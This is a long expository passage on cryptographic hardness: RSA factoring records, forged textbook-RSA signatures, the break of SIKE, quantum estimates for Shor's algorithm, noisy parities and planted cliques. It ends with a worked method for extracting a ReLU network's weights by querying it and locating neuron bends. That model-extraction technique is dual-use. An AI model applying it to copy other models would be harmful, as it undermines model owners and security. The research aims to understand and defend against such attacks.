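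With p = 5, q = 11 and e = 3, for instance, N is 55. The message 8 encrypts to 17, the remainder when 8^3 = 512 is divided by 55. The matching private exponent d is 7, and dividing 17^7 by 55 leaves 8, which recovers the message. Calculating d requires knowing p and q, because ed must leave 1 when divided by the least common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1. The exponent 27 also works, but it decrypts every message to the same result as 7, so the two count as one key.

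A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so N determines p and q, and they determine d up to this harmless duplication. This involves no probability, and the number of spurious keys is exactly zero even before the owner receives any messages.

There is no obvious way to factor N by testing p one digit at a time. If N ends in 1, its factors may end in 1 and 1, in 3 and 7, or in 9 and 9. Longer endings have the same problem, because for every possible ending of p, exactly one ending of q gives the right last digits of N. A solver who works backwards from the last digit can't reject any ending of p until the numbers are long enough for their size to matter.

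### How far factoring has got

The best methods look for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N, instead of guessing p. For N = 55, 8^2 = 64 and 3^2 = 9 both leave remainder 9. Their difference, (8 − 3)(8 + 3), is a multiple of 55, and the two brackets equal the factors 5 and 11. For large N nobody can find such squares directly, so the *number field sieve* builds them from billions of smaller equations between numbers with only small prime factors. Machines can collect these equations independently. A large matrix calculation then finds a combination in which every prime occurs an even number of times, which makes both sides squares.

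Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) explain in *Quantum Woof* that the sieve's running time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than any exponential. For a modulus N, it takes roughly exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)) steps. This formula has long depended on unproven assumptions about how often useful equations turn up. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reports that six AI-generated papers from Google Research claim to prove the formula without those assumptions. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, pointed out that this doesn't make the sieve faster. Such a proof also wouldn't rule out a faster method.

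The RSA company published a list of challenge numbers in 1991, and people still use them to measure progress.

| Number | Size in bits | Factored | Reported work |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | 4,900 GPU-days |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | about 10 days on up to 2,048 GPUs |

*RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that 2,450 of the 2,700 core-years for RSA-250 were spent collecting equations and 250 on the matrix. Emmanuel Thomé, one of the researchers who factored RSA-250, told Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that he expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 in about two weeks, using graphics processors worth about $414,000 at the market rate. Root.cz's *Bolo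 faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that he used the same sieve and that AI coding agents helped adapt the software. Lu estimates that collecting equations cost about a tenth as much as in the best earlier public work. His matrix had 656 million rows.

Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored the largest of the three, RSA-896, later that month. He used Claude to coordinate the computing and introduced no new algorithm, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* gives the duration, and Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) gives the number of processors. Together, these figures imply that the factorization took no more than about 20,000 GPU-days. This is consistent with the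 formula above, which predicts 2.6 times the work of RSA-260, or nearly 13,000 GPU-days at Lu's efficiency.

RSA keys in current use have at least 2,048 bits. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, rates RSA-260 as equivalent to a 74-bit symmetric key and a 2,048-bit modulus as equivalent to a 107-bit one. That 33-bit difference means about 9 billion times as much work. At Lu's prices, factoring a 2,048-bit modulus would cost about $3.6 quadrillion, around thirty times what the world economy produces in a year. Better engineering can reduce that cost, as it did for RSA-260, but it would have to do so by many orders of magnitude to make the factoring affordable.

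In late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor 2,048-bit numbers. No company claimed this, and the results Anthropic published on 30 November concerned other problems. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* explains that the results were theoretical attacks on newer systems designed to replace RSA, and would require an impossibly large quantum computer.

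### Using a key without finding it

An enemy may be able to do what the private key's owner does without having the key. In "textbook" RSA, the owner signs a number x by raising it to the power d and keeping the remainder after division by N. Researchers at UC San Diego and the French institute Inria showed in September 2026 how to forge such signatures without learning d, p or q. They had a commercial security device sign about 2^32, or 4 billion, numbers of their choice. After a long calculation on these signatures, they could forge ones that the device had never produced.

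For a 1,024-bit key, the attack on textbook RSA signatures took 1,380 core-years of preparatory calculation and another 180 to forge new signatures. *Des chercheurs publient une nouvelle méthode pour casser les signatures RSA*, a French report, estimates that factoring such a key would take 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years. For a 2,048-bit key, the attack would take about 2^90 operations instead of 2^112, according to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*. The attack doesn't work on ordinary website certificates, where numbers are put into a fixed format before being signed.

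An observer with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from the device's 4 billion answers, because N already determines d and the observer could calculate every answer without asking. For a realistic attacker, the same answers reduce the work by a factor of several hundred. Evidence can therefore make a task easier even when it adds no information about the key.

### SIKE and a better algorithm

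In July 2022 the US standards institute NIST was still considering a public-key system called SIKE, designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. NIST's candidates had to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, and SIKE's smallest version appeared to be. About a month later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published a program that found a private key for that version in 62 minutes on a single processor core.

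SIKE uses elliptic curves, whose points can be added together by a geometric rule. The private key selects an *isogeny*, a map that preserves this addition, from a standard curve to another curve. In the version that was broken, the map consists of 137 small steps with about three choices at each, which makes about 3^137, or 2^217, possible keys. The owner publishes the final curve and where the map sends two agreed points of the standard curve. The other party needs these extra points to complete the exchange.

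A few lines of algebra prove that the extra points determine the map. The map respects addition, so where it sends those two points fixes where it sends all 2^432 points that we can make by adding them together repeatedly. Two different maps of this kind can agree on at most 4 × 3^137 points, or about 2^219, so only one map fits the public key.

Castryck and Decru used the same extra points to find the map. A theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani published in 1997 let them test a guess about the beginning of the path without guessing the rest. From the guess and the published points, they constructed a map that starts from a pair of elliptic curves. The map ends in another such pair if the guess is right and almost always in a different kind of object if it's wrong, and a computer can tell which. The attack could therefore extend the path a little at a time, with a few hundred tests instead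 of 3^137. SIKE's designers hadn't realized that the published points allowed partial guesses to be checked, which is also what makes newspaper cryptograms easy.

A new algorithm broke SIKE using only an ordinary processor and the public key available to everyone. Kani's theorem was 14 years older than the key-exchange method behind SIKE, so anyone who had seen the connection could have broken the system on the day it appeared.

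### Quantum computers

The threat to RSA comes from quantum computers. They work with *qubits*, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and for some problems this allows methods that an ordinary computer can't imitate efficiently. The mathematician Peter Shor found such a method for factoring in 1994.

Shor's algorithm factors N using the remainders left when successive powers of a number a are divided by N. These remainders eventually repeat. Divided by 55, for example, the powers of 2 leave 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 9 and so on, reaching 1 after 20 steps and then starting again. Halfway through the cycle, 2^10 leaves 34. As in the sieve, this gives two squares with the same remainder, since 34^2 and 1^2 both leave 1. Their difference, (34 − 1)(34 + 1), is therefore a multiple of 55, and 33 shares the factor 11 with 55, while 35 shares the factor 5. For a 2,048-bit modulus, the cycle is far too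 long to follow step by step. A quantum computer can process all the powers together and extract the cycle's length from the pattern they form, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the length of N.

AES has no such cycle to exploit, and the gain from a quantum computer is much smaller. The best general quantum search method, which Lov Grover found in 1996, would need more than 10^19 steps to find a 128-bit key. Even at a microsecond per step, one machine would take over 400,000 years.

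The size of the machine needed to run Shor's algorithm depends mainly on error correction. Physical qubits have frequent errors, so designers combine many of them into one reliable *logical* qubit. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) takes as its baseline an earlier estimate for RSA-2048 of about 6,190 logical qubits and 2.7 billion Toffoli gates, which are basic operations on three qubits. In 2019 that meant 20 million physical qubits. A method from 2024 needs about a sixth as many logical qubits, but 2 trillion gates. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) reduces that gate count and estimates that less than a million physical qubits could factor RSA-2048 in less than a week.

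Estimates from 2026 assume other kinds of hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses individual atoms as qubits. It calculates that factoring RSA-2048 would take 67,000 qubits, or 102,000 if the machine does more of the work in parallel; the 10,000 in its title does not apply to RSA-2048. Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, divide the atoms among linked modules and find that this lengthens the computation by only 16%. The lowest figure comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026). Cat qubits are superconducting circuits that strongly suppress bit flips, one of the two main types of error, so error correction needs fewer qubits.

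| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Assumed hardware | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Superconducting | 20 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | Superconducting | Under 1 million |
| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, March 2026 | Atoms | 67,000 to 102,000 |
| Xue and Covey, May 2026 | Atoms, in linked modules | 500,000 |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 |

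The cat-qubit machine would take 3.14 days. The estimate fell from 20 million qubits to about 23,000 partly because algorithms improved and partly because it assumes better qubits, so the drop doesn't measure how much closer the attack has come. The lowest estimate assumes that a cat qubit goes a century without a bit flip. According to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*, the French company Alice & Bob, which led the study, has so far achieved 44 minutes. Even with one bit flip per hour, though, the estimate only doubles, to 45,000 qubits.

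A bigger obstacle is that nobody has a working quantum computer close to this size. The largest array of qubits, at the California Institute of Technology, holds about 6,100 atoms, but it can't run Shor's algorithm. Gutmann and Neuhaus report that an attempt to factor 35 failed because errors accumulated too quickly. Cook remarks that quantum computers can't yet factor even 21 "without cheating". In the demonstrations with such small numbers, the experimenters simplified the circuit by using the factors they already knew.

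On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency nevertheless called for an immediate move to systems designed to resist quantum computers, partly because an enemy can record messages now and wait for a quantum computer to decrypt them. If the parties used RSA to exchange the key for a conversation, the recording and the public modulus determine everything they said, and replacing RSA later won't protect that conversation.

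## Hidden rules in noisy data: parities and planted cliques

The designers of AES and RSA set out to make a key hard to find, but the same difficulty can arise in ordinary data analysis. Kireeva and Bandeira (2025), in *Average-case complexity in statistical inference*, describe a *statistical-to-computational gap* as a range of conditions in which the data are enough to solve a problem but nobody knows a fast algorithm for it. Two of the simplest examples are finding a rule that adds up secret bits when some of the answers are wrong, and finding a fully connected group hidden in a random network.

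### A parity rule without noise

Suppose each example is a row of n random bits with a label, and the label depends on a secret subset of the positions. The label is 1 if the row has an odd number of ones in those positions and 0 if it has an even number. In other words, the label is the *parity* of the bits in those positions, or their sum modulo 2. If the secret positions are the first and third of four, the row 1011 has label 0 and the row 0110 has label 1.

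The secret is a string of bits s1 to sn, with a 1 for every position that counts. Each example is then a linear equation. For instance, the row 1011 with label 0 gives s1 + s3 + s4 = 0 (mod 2). Each new equation halves the number of candidates unless it follows from the earlier ones, so about n examples determine the rule. Gaussian elimination then finds it. This method adds one equation containing s1 to every other equation containing s1, which cancels s1 there, and repeats the step for the other unknowns until each equation has only one. For n = 512, this takes about n^3, or 134 million, bit operations, which a computer does in well under a second.

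Elimination needs about 512 equations even if fewer would determine the rule. Suppose the observer knows that the rule uses exactly 20 of the 512 positions. There are only about 2^118 such rules, so some 130 examples almost certainly leave just one. But 130 equations in 512 unknowns have at least 2^382 solutions, and elimination doesn't show which of them contains exactly 20 ones. According to *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015), the fastest known method for so few examples takes roughly as many steps as there are ways to choose half that many positions from the 512. For 10 positions, that is about 3 × 10^20 steps. With another 390 examples, elimination would find the same rule in a fraction of a second.

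### How many noisy examples fix the rule

Now flip each label with probability 12.5%. A label that is wrong one time in eight still carries some information, namely

1 + (1/8) log2(1/8) + (7/8) log2(7/8) = 0.456 bits.

The rest of the calculation is the same as for the unicity distance, with 0.456 bits per example in place of 3.2 bits per letter. After m examples, the expected number of wrong rules that fit the labels as well as the right one is about 2^(n − 0.456m). This number falls to one at m = 2.19n, or about 1,120 examples for n = 512.

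With slightly more data, the right rule fits clearly better than any wrong one. Out of 1,400 labels, it disagrees with about 175, give or take 12, while a typical wrong rule disagrees with 700. Some of the 2^512 wrong rules will do much better than that by luck, but even the luckiest should disagree with about 224. An observer with unlimited computing power can therefore find the right rule by counting the disagreements for every rule and picking the one with the fewest.

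A realistic observer can't try all 2^512 rules, and counting a guess's disagreements with the labels doesn't show when the guess is nearly right. A rule with 511 of the 512 bits correct disagrees with about half the labels, just like a rule chosen at random, because the one wrong bit changes the prediction for half of all rows. Improving a guess a little at a time therefore fails here, as it does against AES.

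### Why elimination fails

Gaussian elimination fails because adding equations increases the noise. The sum of two equations has a wrong label if exactly one of the two labels was wrong, which happens with probability 2 × (1/8) × (7/8) = 21.9%. The sum of k equations has a wrong label with probability (1 − 0.75^k)/2.

| Equations added together | Probability that the resulting label is wrong |
|---|---|
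| 1 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 21.9% |
| 4 | 34.2% |
| 8 | 45.0% |
| 16 | 49.5% |
| 256 | 50%, less about 2^(−107) |

Once elimination has isolated one of the 512 unknowns, the final equation is typically the sum of about half the original ones, or 256, so its label is practically random. Detecting the tiny remaining bias would take a majority vote among about 2^212 such equations.

The solver could instead pick 512 examples at random and hope that all their labels are right. Elimination then gives a candidate rule, which the solver can check against the remaining examples. With 1,120 examples, about 140 of them mislabelled, a random choice of 512 contains no wrong labels with probability 2^(−135). With a million examples, the probability rises to 2^(−99). More evidence reduces the work, as in Shannon's work characteristic, but 2^99 attempts are still far too many.

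Refinements of this idea are called *information set decoding*. Shiu (2026), in *Quantum Approaches to Learning Parity with Noise*, reports that they are the best known conventional attacks on HQC and Classic McEliece, two encryption systems meant to resist quantum computers, and that their running time is exponential at the sizes of interest. Shiu also explores a quantum approach that would generate further noisy examples, which might help to shrink the problem, but would probably not find the secret directly.

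### Cancelling many unknowns at once

Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman present a better method in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. The method needs few additions because it uses a huge number of examples.

For n = 512, a solver could divide the positions into seven blocks of about 73. The solver sorts the examples into groups that agree on the first block, then adds one member of each group to all the others. Each addition cancels about 73 unknowns. After six rounds, one for each of the first six blocks, only the last block remains, and each equation is the sum of 64 original ones. Each equation's label is right with probability 1/2 + 2^(−28), and about 2^60 such equations are enough to determine the last block.

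Sorting is the demanding step because a block has 2^73 possible patterns, so the solver has to start with about 6 × 10^22 examples to have enough that match. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) gives the general figure as 2^O(n/log n) for both the time and the number of examples, which is only slightly better than exponential. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) still lists it as the best known bound on the time.

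A variant by Vadim Lyubashevsky needs only n^(1+ε) examples, for any positive constant ε. It makes new examples by adding up small sets of old ones. But the new examples are noisier, and the running time rises to 2^O(n/log log n).

The work of finding a rule may also depend on what the observer already has when the labels arrive. Suppose that a system keeps reusing the same rows of input bits, and that the noise rate is on the order of (log n)^2/n. *Decoding Balanced Linear Codes With Preprocessing* (2025) describes a method that does one very long calculation on the rows and can then handle any labels for them quickly. The long calculation is infeasible, so the method doesn't break the encryption systems that rely on such noise rates.

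### No weak secrets, and no easier test

Noisy parities have no equivalent of the weak keys in some ciphers, which are easier to find than the rest. Anyone can pick a random subset of positions and add the parity of each example's bits in those positions to its label. The labels then follow the sum of the two rules, which is equally likely to be any rule. If a method worked for only one rule in a thousand, an observer could apply it to about a thousand versions of the data, each made with a new random subset, and expect to succeed with one of them.

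Detecting that a rule exists is also no easier than finding it. Suppose someone had an efficient test that distinguished noisy parity labels from coin tosses. To learn whether the first position belongs to the secret subset, they could replace the first bit of every row with a new random bit. The labels would still follow the parity of the altered rows if the position is outside the subset, but would be coin tosses independent of those rows if it is inside. They could use the test to tell these cases apart, and repeating the experiment for each of the 512 positions would recover the whole rule. So if noisy parities are hard to find, the labels are computationally indistinguishable from random ones, even though 1,400 of them are enough for an observer with unlimited computing power to identify the rule.

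### Kearns and Valiant's link between learning and cryptography

Noise isn't essential to the difficulty. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989), Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that if standard cryptography is secure, no efficient method can learn certain simple classes of rules even from perfectly labelled examples. To succeed, the learner would only need to produce a program, in any form, that predicts the labels slightly better than chance.

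One of their rules takes an RSA ciphertext and outputs the last bit of the decrypted message. With the small key from the previous section (N = 55, e = 3), the message 8 encrypts to 17, so the input 17 has the label 0. An attacker can produce as many of these examples as they like without the private key, by choosing messages, encrypting them and noting their last bits. A learning method that could predict the labels of new inputs would let the attacker read the last bit of other people's messages. Cryptographers had already shown that anyone who can predict that bit reliably better than chance can decrypt whole messages, so an efficient learner would break RSA.

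The proof also requires the rule to be simple. Someone who knows the private exponent can compute the label with a short calculation, which Kearns and Valiant shortened further by including some powers of the ciphertext in the input. A logical formula of moderate size can then express the rule, as can a neural network with a small fixed number of layers.

Moderate amounts of data nevertheless determine such a rule, at least approximately. About 2^1,000,000 rules can be written down in a million bits. Each rule that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs has at most a 0.99^m chance of matching m random examples. With 70 million examples, this chance is so small that almost certainly none of the bad rules fits them all. An observer with unlimited computing power could then take any rule of this length that fits and predict new labels with 99% accuracy.

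### A clique in a random graph

The second problem starts with a network of n vertices, where a fair coin toss decides whether each pair is linked. Then k vertices are chosen at random, and every pair among them is linked. The task is to find this planted *clique*, or fully linked set.

A random graph also contains cliques that nobody planted. The expected number with k vertices is the number of ways to choose k vertices times 2^(−k(k−1)/2), the probability that every pair of those vertices is linked. In a graph with a million vertices, this gives about 130 cliques of size 33, but a clique of size 34 in only about one graph in 2,000. The usual formula for the size of the largest natural clique, 2 log2 n, gives 40, which is a little high here because the formula leaves out terms that matter less as n grows.

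A planted clique of 40 is therefore almost certainly the only one of its size. The most likely alternative would be 39 of its members plus one outsider linked by chance to all 39. The expected number of such cliques is 40 × 1,000,000 × 2^(−39), or about one in 14,000. Anyone can check a proposed answer by looking at 780 pairs.

Finding the planted clique by building up cliques one vertex at a time would mean going through about 2^156 of them. For general n, exhaustive search takes n^O(log n) steps, which is more than any polynomial but far less than the exponential time of the best attacks on noisy parities. For this reason, Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, calls planted clique "among the easiest of the hard problems".

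### Why the known methods stop near √n

The square root of a million is 1,000, so the known efficient methods need a clique about 25 times as large as the 40 vertices that would determine the answer. They miss small cliques because a small clique hardly changes anything that is easy to count.

| Quantity, for a million vertices | Chance variation (one standard deviation) | Added by a clique of 40 | Added by a clique of 1,000 |
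|---|---|---|---|
| Links in the whole graph | 354,000 | 390 | 250,000 |
| Links of one clique member | 500 | 20 | 500 |

A member of the smaller clique has about 20 extra links, but the number of links per vertex already varies by 500. The clique would have to contain several thousand vertices for all its members to stand out by this count alone. *Spectral* methods do better by treating the table of links as a matrix and looking for a pattern across all the vertices together. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures its strongest overall pattern, reveals the presence of a clique once k exceeds about √n.

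The limit is less sharp than this suggests. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, trace how the required running time rises as the clique gets smaller. A method from 2015 finds cliques of 0.61√n vertices in time roughly proportional to the number of pairs of vertices. Kunisky and Mao count certain small patterns of present and absent links, and find cliques of 0.33√n vertices in about n^2.37 steps. These results are for very large n, but applied to a million vertices they would give cliques of about 610 and 330.

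An older trick can find smaller cliques but takes much longer. The algorithm guesses one member of the clique and keeps only the vertices linked to it. A correct guess keeps the rest of the clique but removes about half of the other vertices, so the clique becomes about √2 times larger relative to the square root of the graph's size. Finding a member by random guessing takes about n/k attempts. Finding a clique half as large requires two more correct guesses, which multiplies the running time by about n.

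There is a polynomial-time method for finding cliques of √n/10 vertices and another, with a larger exponent, for cliques of √n/100. For cliques that grow more slowly than √n, such as those of n^0.49 vertices, the exponent would have to keep rising as n grows, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

### The evidence that smaller cliques are hard to find

As with ciphers, even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that planted cliques are hard to find, because it would establish only worst-case hardness and the clique sits in a random graph. Li (2026) explains in *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* that researchers therefore rely instead on reductions between random problems and proofs that restricted classes of algorithms fail.

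A *reduction* efficiently converts a random graph with a planted clique into random data for another problem, so that a solution to the second problem yields the clique. Researchers have found such reductions to several statistical tasks, including detecting a block of raised values in a noisy matrix and finding a direction of high variance that involves only a few variables. These reductions mainly support the claim that the tasks are hard if planted clique is. They are only indirect evidence that planted clique itself is hard, because a fast algorithm for any of the tasks would also find cliques, and no one working on them has found one.

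Cryptographers have also begun to build on the assumption. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) constructs public-key encryption from planted clique combined with noisy parity equations that each involve only a few unknowns. It uses a stronger conjecture than usual, under which even algorithms with certain superpolynomial running times can't detect a clique of n^δ vertices, for some δ below 1/2. Some proofs that a planted backdoor is undetectable also rest on clique or lattice assumptions.

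The second substitute is to prove that particular families of algorithms fail. *Statistical-query* algorithms, for example, can request only averages over the data, and the answers may contain small errors. They need exponentially many queries to learn a parity, because any two parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so almost every average looks the same whichever parity is correct. Other results cover algorithms that try to improve a guess step by step.

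Each of these families leaves out some methods that work. Gaussian elimination learns noiseless parities, even though statistical queries can't. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's method tolerates noise, and it runs in polynomial time if the secret positions all lie among the first log n × log log n, where statistical queries need more than polynomial time. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, mention a problem about four-dimensional arrays of size p in each direction, where statistical queries need at least p^3 samples and a spectral method needs about p^2. They also note that step-by-step searches for a clique still face obstacles at clique sizes where other methods succeed.

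### Low-degree polynomials

The family that researchers now use most consists of *low-degree polynomials*. Write a 1 for every linked pair of vertices and a 0 for every other pair. The total number of links is then a polynomial of degree 1, because it adds up single variables. The number of triangles has degree 3, because each triangle is a product of three variables. To see how well a polynomial f can detect a clique, one calculates

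(average of f with a planted clique − average of f without one) / (standard deviation of f without one).

The *low-degree advantage* is the largest value that any polynomial of degree D or less can achieve. If it stays bounded as n grows, no such polynomial can reliably separate the two cases by this measure.

The usual benchmark is a degree of about log n, which is high enough to imitate many spectral methods, since these in effect multiply a matrix by itself about log n times. According to Wein, if the size k of a planted clique grows like n^a with a above 1/2, degree 1 is enough to detect the clique, but if a is below 1/2, polynomials fail up to a degree of nearly (log n)^2. Polynomials of much higher degree could hardly fail, because they can carry out the exhaustive search by multiplying together all the pairs in a possible clique, which for a clique of 40 gives a product of degree 780.

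This is a theorem, unlike the claim that no efficient algorithm exists. How much we can infer from it about other algorithms depends on whether they can do anything useful that low-degree polynomials can't. Wein lists dozens of statistical problems in which the polynomials begin to succeed at about the same point as the best known efficient algorithms.

### Lattice methods and other exceptions

Parities without noise are again an exception. Suppose each equation involves three randomly chosen unknowns out of n. Low-degree polynomials need about n^1.5 equations to distinguish labels that follow a hidden rule from random labels, while elimination needs only somewhat more than n. If a small constant fraction of the labels is wrong, elimination fails, and researchers believe that any efficient method needs about n^1.5 equations.

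Another exception comes from *lattices*. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors, and the LLL algorithm, named after Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász, efficiently finds a fairly short vector in one. It can solve some versions of Diffie and Hellman's puzzle about the published sum of some of 100 known numbers. With 32-bit numbers, many selections could give the published sum, but with 10,000-bit numbers, almost certainly only one does. The extra digits also make that selection easy to find, because one can build a lattice in which it corresponds to a vector of length at most 10 and every vector that isn't a multiple of it is vastly longer. LLL may return a vector about 2^50 times longer than the shortest, but the other vectors are longer still, so it must return the right one or a multiple of it.

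The same approach solves some problems that low-degree methods predict to be hard. In one, the task is to find a vector whose n entries are all +1 or −1 in an otherwise random d-dimensional space. Wein reports that low-degree methods need d to be well below √n (100 when n = 10,000), while LLL succeeds for every d up to n − 1 (9,999). However, LLL needs nearly exact data, and a small amount of noise makes it fail.

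These examples suggested that low-degree predictions might be reliable whenever the data are noisy. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins made this precise for problems where the comparison data are pure coin tosses, relabelling the vertices does not change the planted distribution, and a constant fraction of the entries are replaced by new coin tosses. Hopkins conjectured that if the advantage then stays bounded up to a degree slightly above log n, no polynomial-time algorithm can detect the planted structure.

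The low-degree conjecture is false. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, 2025) first refuted a broader version that also covered longer running times. They used an error-correcting code to construct graphs in which polynomials of degree up to nearly n have zero advantage, although an algorithm can detect the structure in n^O(log n) steps. Mao (*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, 2026) then refuted the original version with a test that takes about n^2 steps, no more than it takes to read the graph.

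Mao gives each vertex a hidden string of bits, and a calculation modulo 2 on two strings determines whether their vertices are linked. The links in any small set of vertex pairs look exactly like coin tosses. The test chooses a number of *anchor* vertices proportional to log n and records which anchors each of √n other vertices is linked to. It extends every record with products of its entries and uses Gaussian elimination to check whether some of the extended records add up to zero. Some almost always do in Mao's graphs, but almost never in a random graph.

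Elimination works here despite the noise because the records are short. If the noise rate is low enough, many records contain no errors, and those are enough to find the pattern. In the noisy parity problem, by contrast, the solver needs 512 correct labels at once.

These counterexamples are artificial, and nobody has found a comparable algebraic pattern in planted clique. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture would have to exclude such patterns when they remain detectable after noise, but defining them is an open problem. Li, writing after the first refutation, still considers low-degree polynomials highly valuable for predicting what efficient algorithms can't do. That seems reasonable for problems that resemble the ones where the predictions have held up, but a low-degree prediction is weaker evidence of hardness than a reduction from a problem that people have tried to solve for decades.

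Planted clique would not quite have met Hopkins's conditions anyway, because every pair in the clique is linked, which makes the problem noiseless in his sense. If 1% of all pairs were replaced by new coin tosses, a clique of 40 would lose about four of its 780 links and no longer be a clique. Wein points out that the lattice results are a warning about noiseless problems like this one. An algorithm that relied on the clique having no missing links, as elimination relies on the labels having no errors, could succeed where low-degree polynomials fail, though no one has found one in decades of work.

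## Recovering a neural network's weights from its answers

A neural network has far more hidden numbers than a cipher or a parity rule, yet some networks are much easier to recover. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated copying a network as a problem in cryptanalysis. The attacker can send the network any input and see its output, and tries to work out its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Similarly, someone attacking a cipher may be able to have chosen texts encrypted and try to work out the key. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, and people design neural networks for accuracy instead, so Carlini and colleagues thought it would be "deeply surprising" if networks were not vulnerable.

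### What the answers determine

A network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant called the *bias*, and applies an *activation function* to the total. Most of this research concerns the ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the layers before the final one are called *hidden*.

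This network has two inputs, x and y, and one hidden layer of two neurons:

f(x, y) = 3 × ReLU(2x + 4y − 8) + 5 × ReLU(x − y).

Doubling everything inside the first ReLU and halving the weight on its output gives

f(x, y) = 1.5 × ReLU(4x + 8y − 16) + 5 × ReLU(x − y).

The two versions give the same output for every input. For x = 5 and y = 0, the first neuron contributes 3 × 2 = 6 in one version and 1.5 × 4 = 6 in the other. Swapping the two neurons doesn't change the output either, so the answers can determine the weights only up to reordering the neurons and rescaling them by positive factors. A negative factor could change the output, because it would switch the neuron on where it used to be off.

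Some ReLU networks have further ambiguities. Suppose a neuron in the second hidden layer has only negative weights and a negative bias. Its inputs are never negative, so it never switches on, and making its weights more negative has no effect. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports that if no layer is wider than the one before, or if every layer is wider than the input, a nonzero share of all weight settings have no ambiguity beyond reordering and rescaling. A particular trained network's weights may not be among them.

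*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) cites classical theorems showing that a network's answers also determine its weights, up to reordering neurons and flipping signs, when its activation function is tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. But the method that recovers ReLU networks does not work on networks with smooth activation functions.

### Finding one neuron at a time

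The output of a ReLU network is *piecewise linear*. It changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a given direction, until some neuron switches on or off and the rate changes. An input at which a neuron switches is a *critical point*. To find one, the attacker measures the slope at both ends of a line segment. If the slopes differ, the segment contains a critical point, which the attacker can locate by repeatedly halving the segment.

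Suppose the attacker has found a bend in the example network at x = 4, y = 0, where the output is 20. They take a step of 0.1 forwards and another backwards from that point, add the two outputs and subtract 2 × 20. On a straight stretch the result would be zero.

| What changes by 0.1 | Output after a step forwards | Output after a step backwards | Sum minus 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 21.1 | 19.5 | 0.6 |
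| y | 20.7 | 20.5 | 1.2 |
| x and y together | 21.8 | 20.0 | 1.8 |

The second neuron does not switch near this point, so its effect on the outputs cancels out of the last column, leaving only the first neuron's. The first neuron's weight for y is twice as large as its weight for x, and both have the same sign, since opposite signs would have given 0.6 in the last row. The neuron's total is zero at the critical point, so if the weights are 1 and 2, the bias must be −4. Apart from scale, these are the original 2, 4 and −8.

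The last column would be the same if the numbers were −1, −2 and 4, because a neuron produces the same bend whether it turns on or off there. To find out which it does, the attacker can change x and y by the same amount, which leaves x − y and therefore the second neuron unchanged. The step backwards leaves the output at 20, so the first neuron must be off on that side, which fits 1, 2 and −4.

An attacker can thus examine each neuron without knowing the rest of the network, much as someone solving a substitution cipher can test one letter at a time. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, note that neural networks, like block ciphers such as AES, alternate linear and nonlinear steps. But changing even one bit of a cipher's input disturbs many of its nonlinear steps, while a small enough change to a network's input switches no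 neurons on or off.

Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any input and treat the second layer as the new first one. They can tell which layer a bend belongs to by applying the first-layer calculation to several bends. Bends caused by the same first-layer neuron give the same weights each time, apart from scale, while bends from deeper layers give results that rarely agree. Deeper layers take more work because about half the neurons feeding into them are off for any given input, so each bend reveals only some of a neuron's weights and the attacker has to combine results from several bends.

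### The attacks of 2020 and 2023

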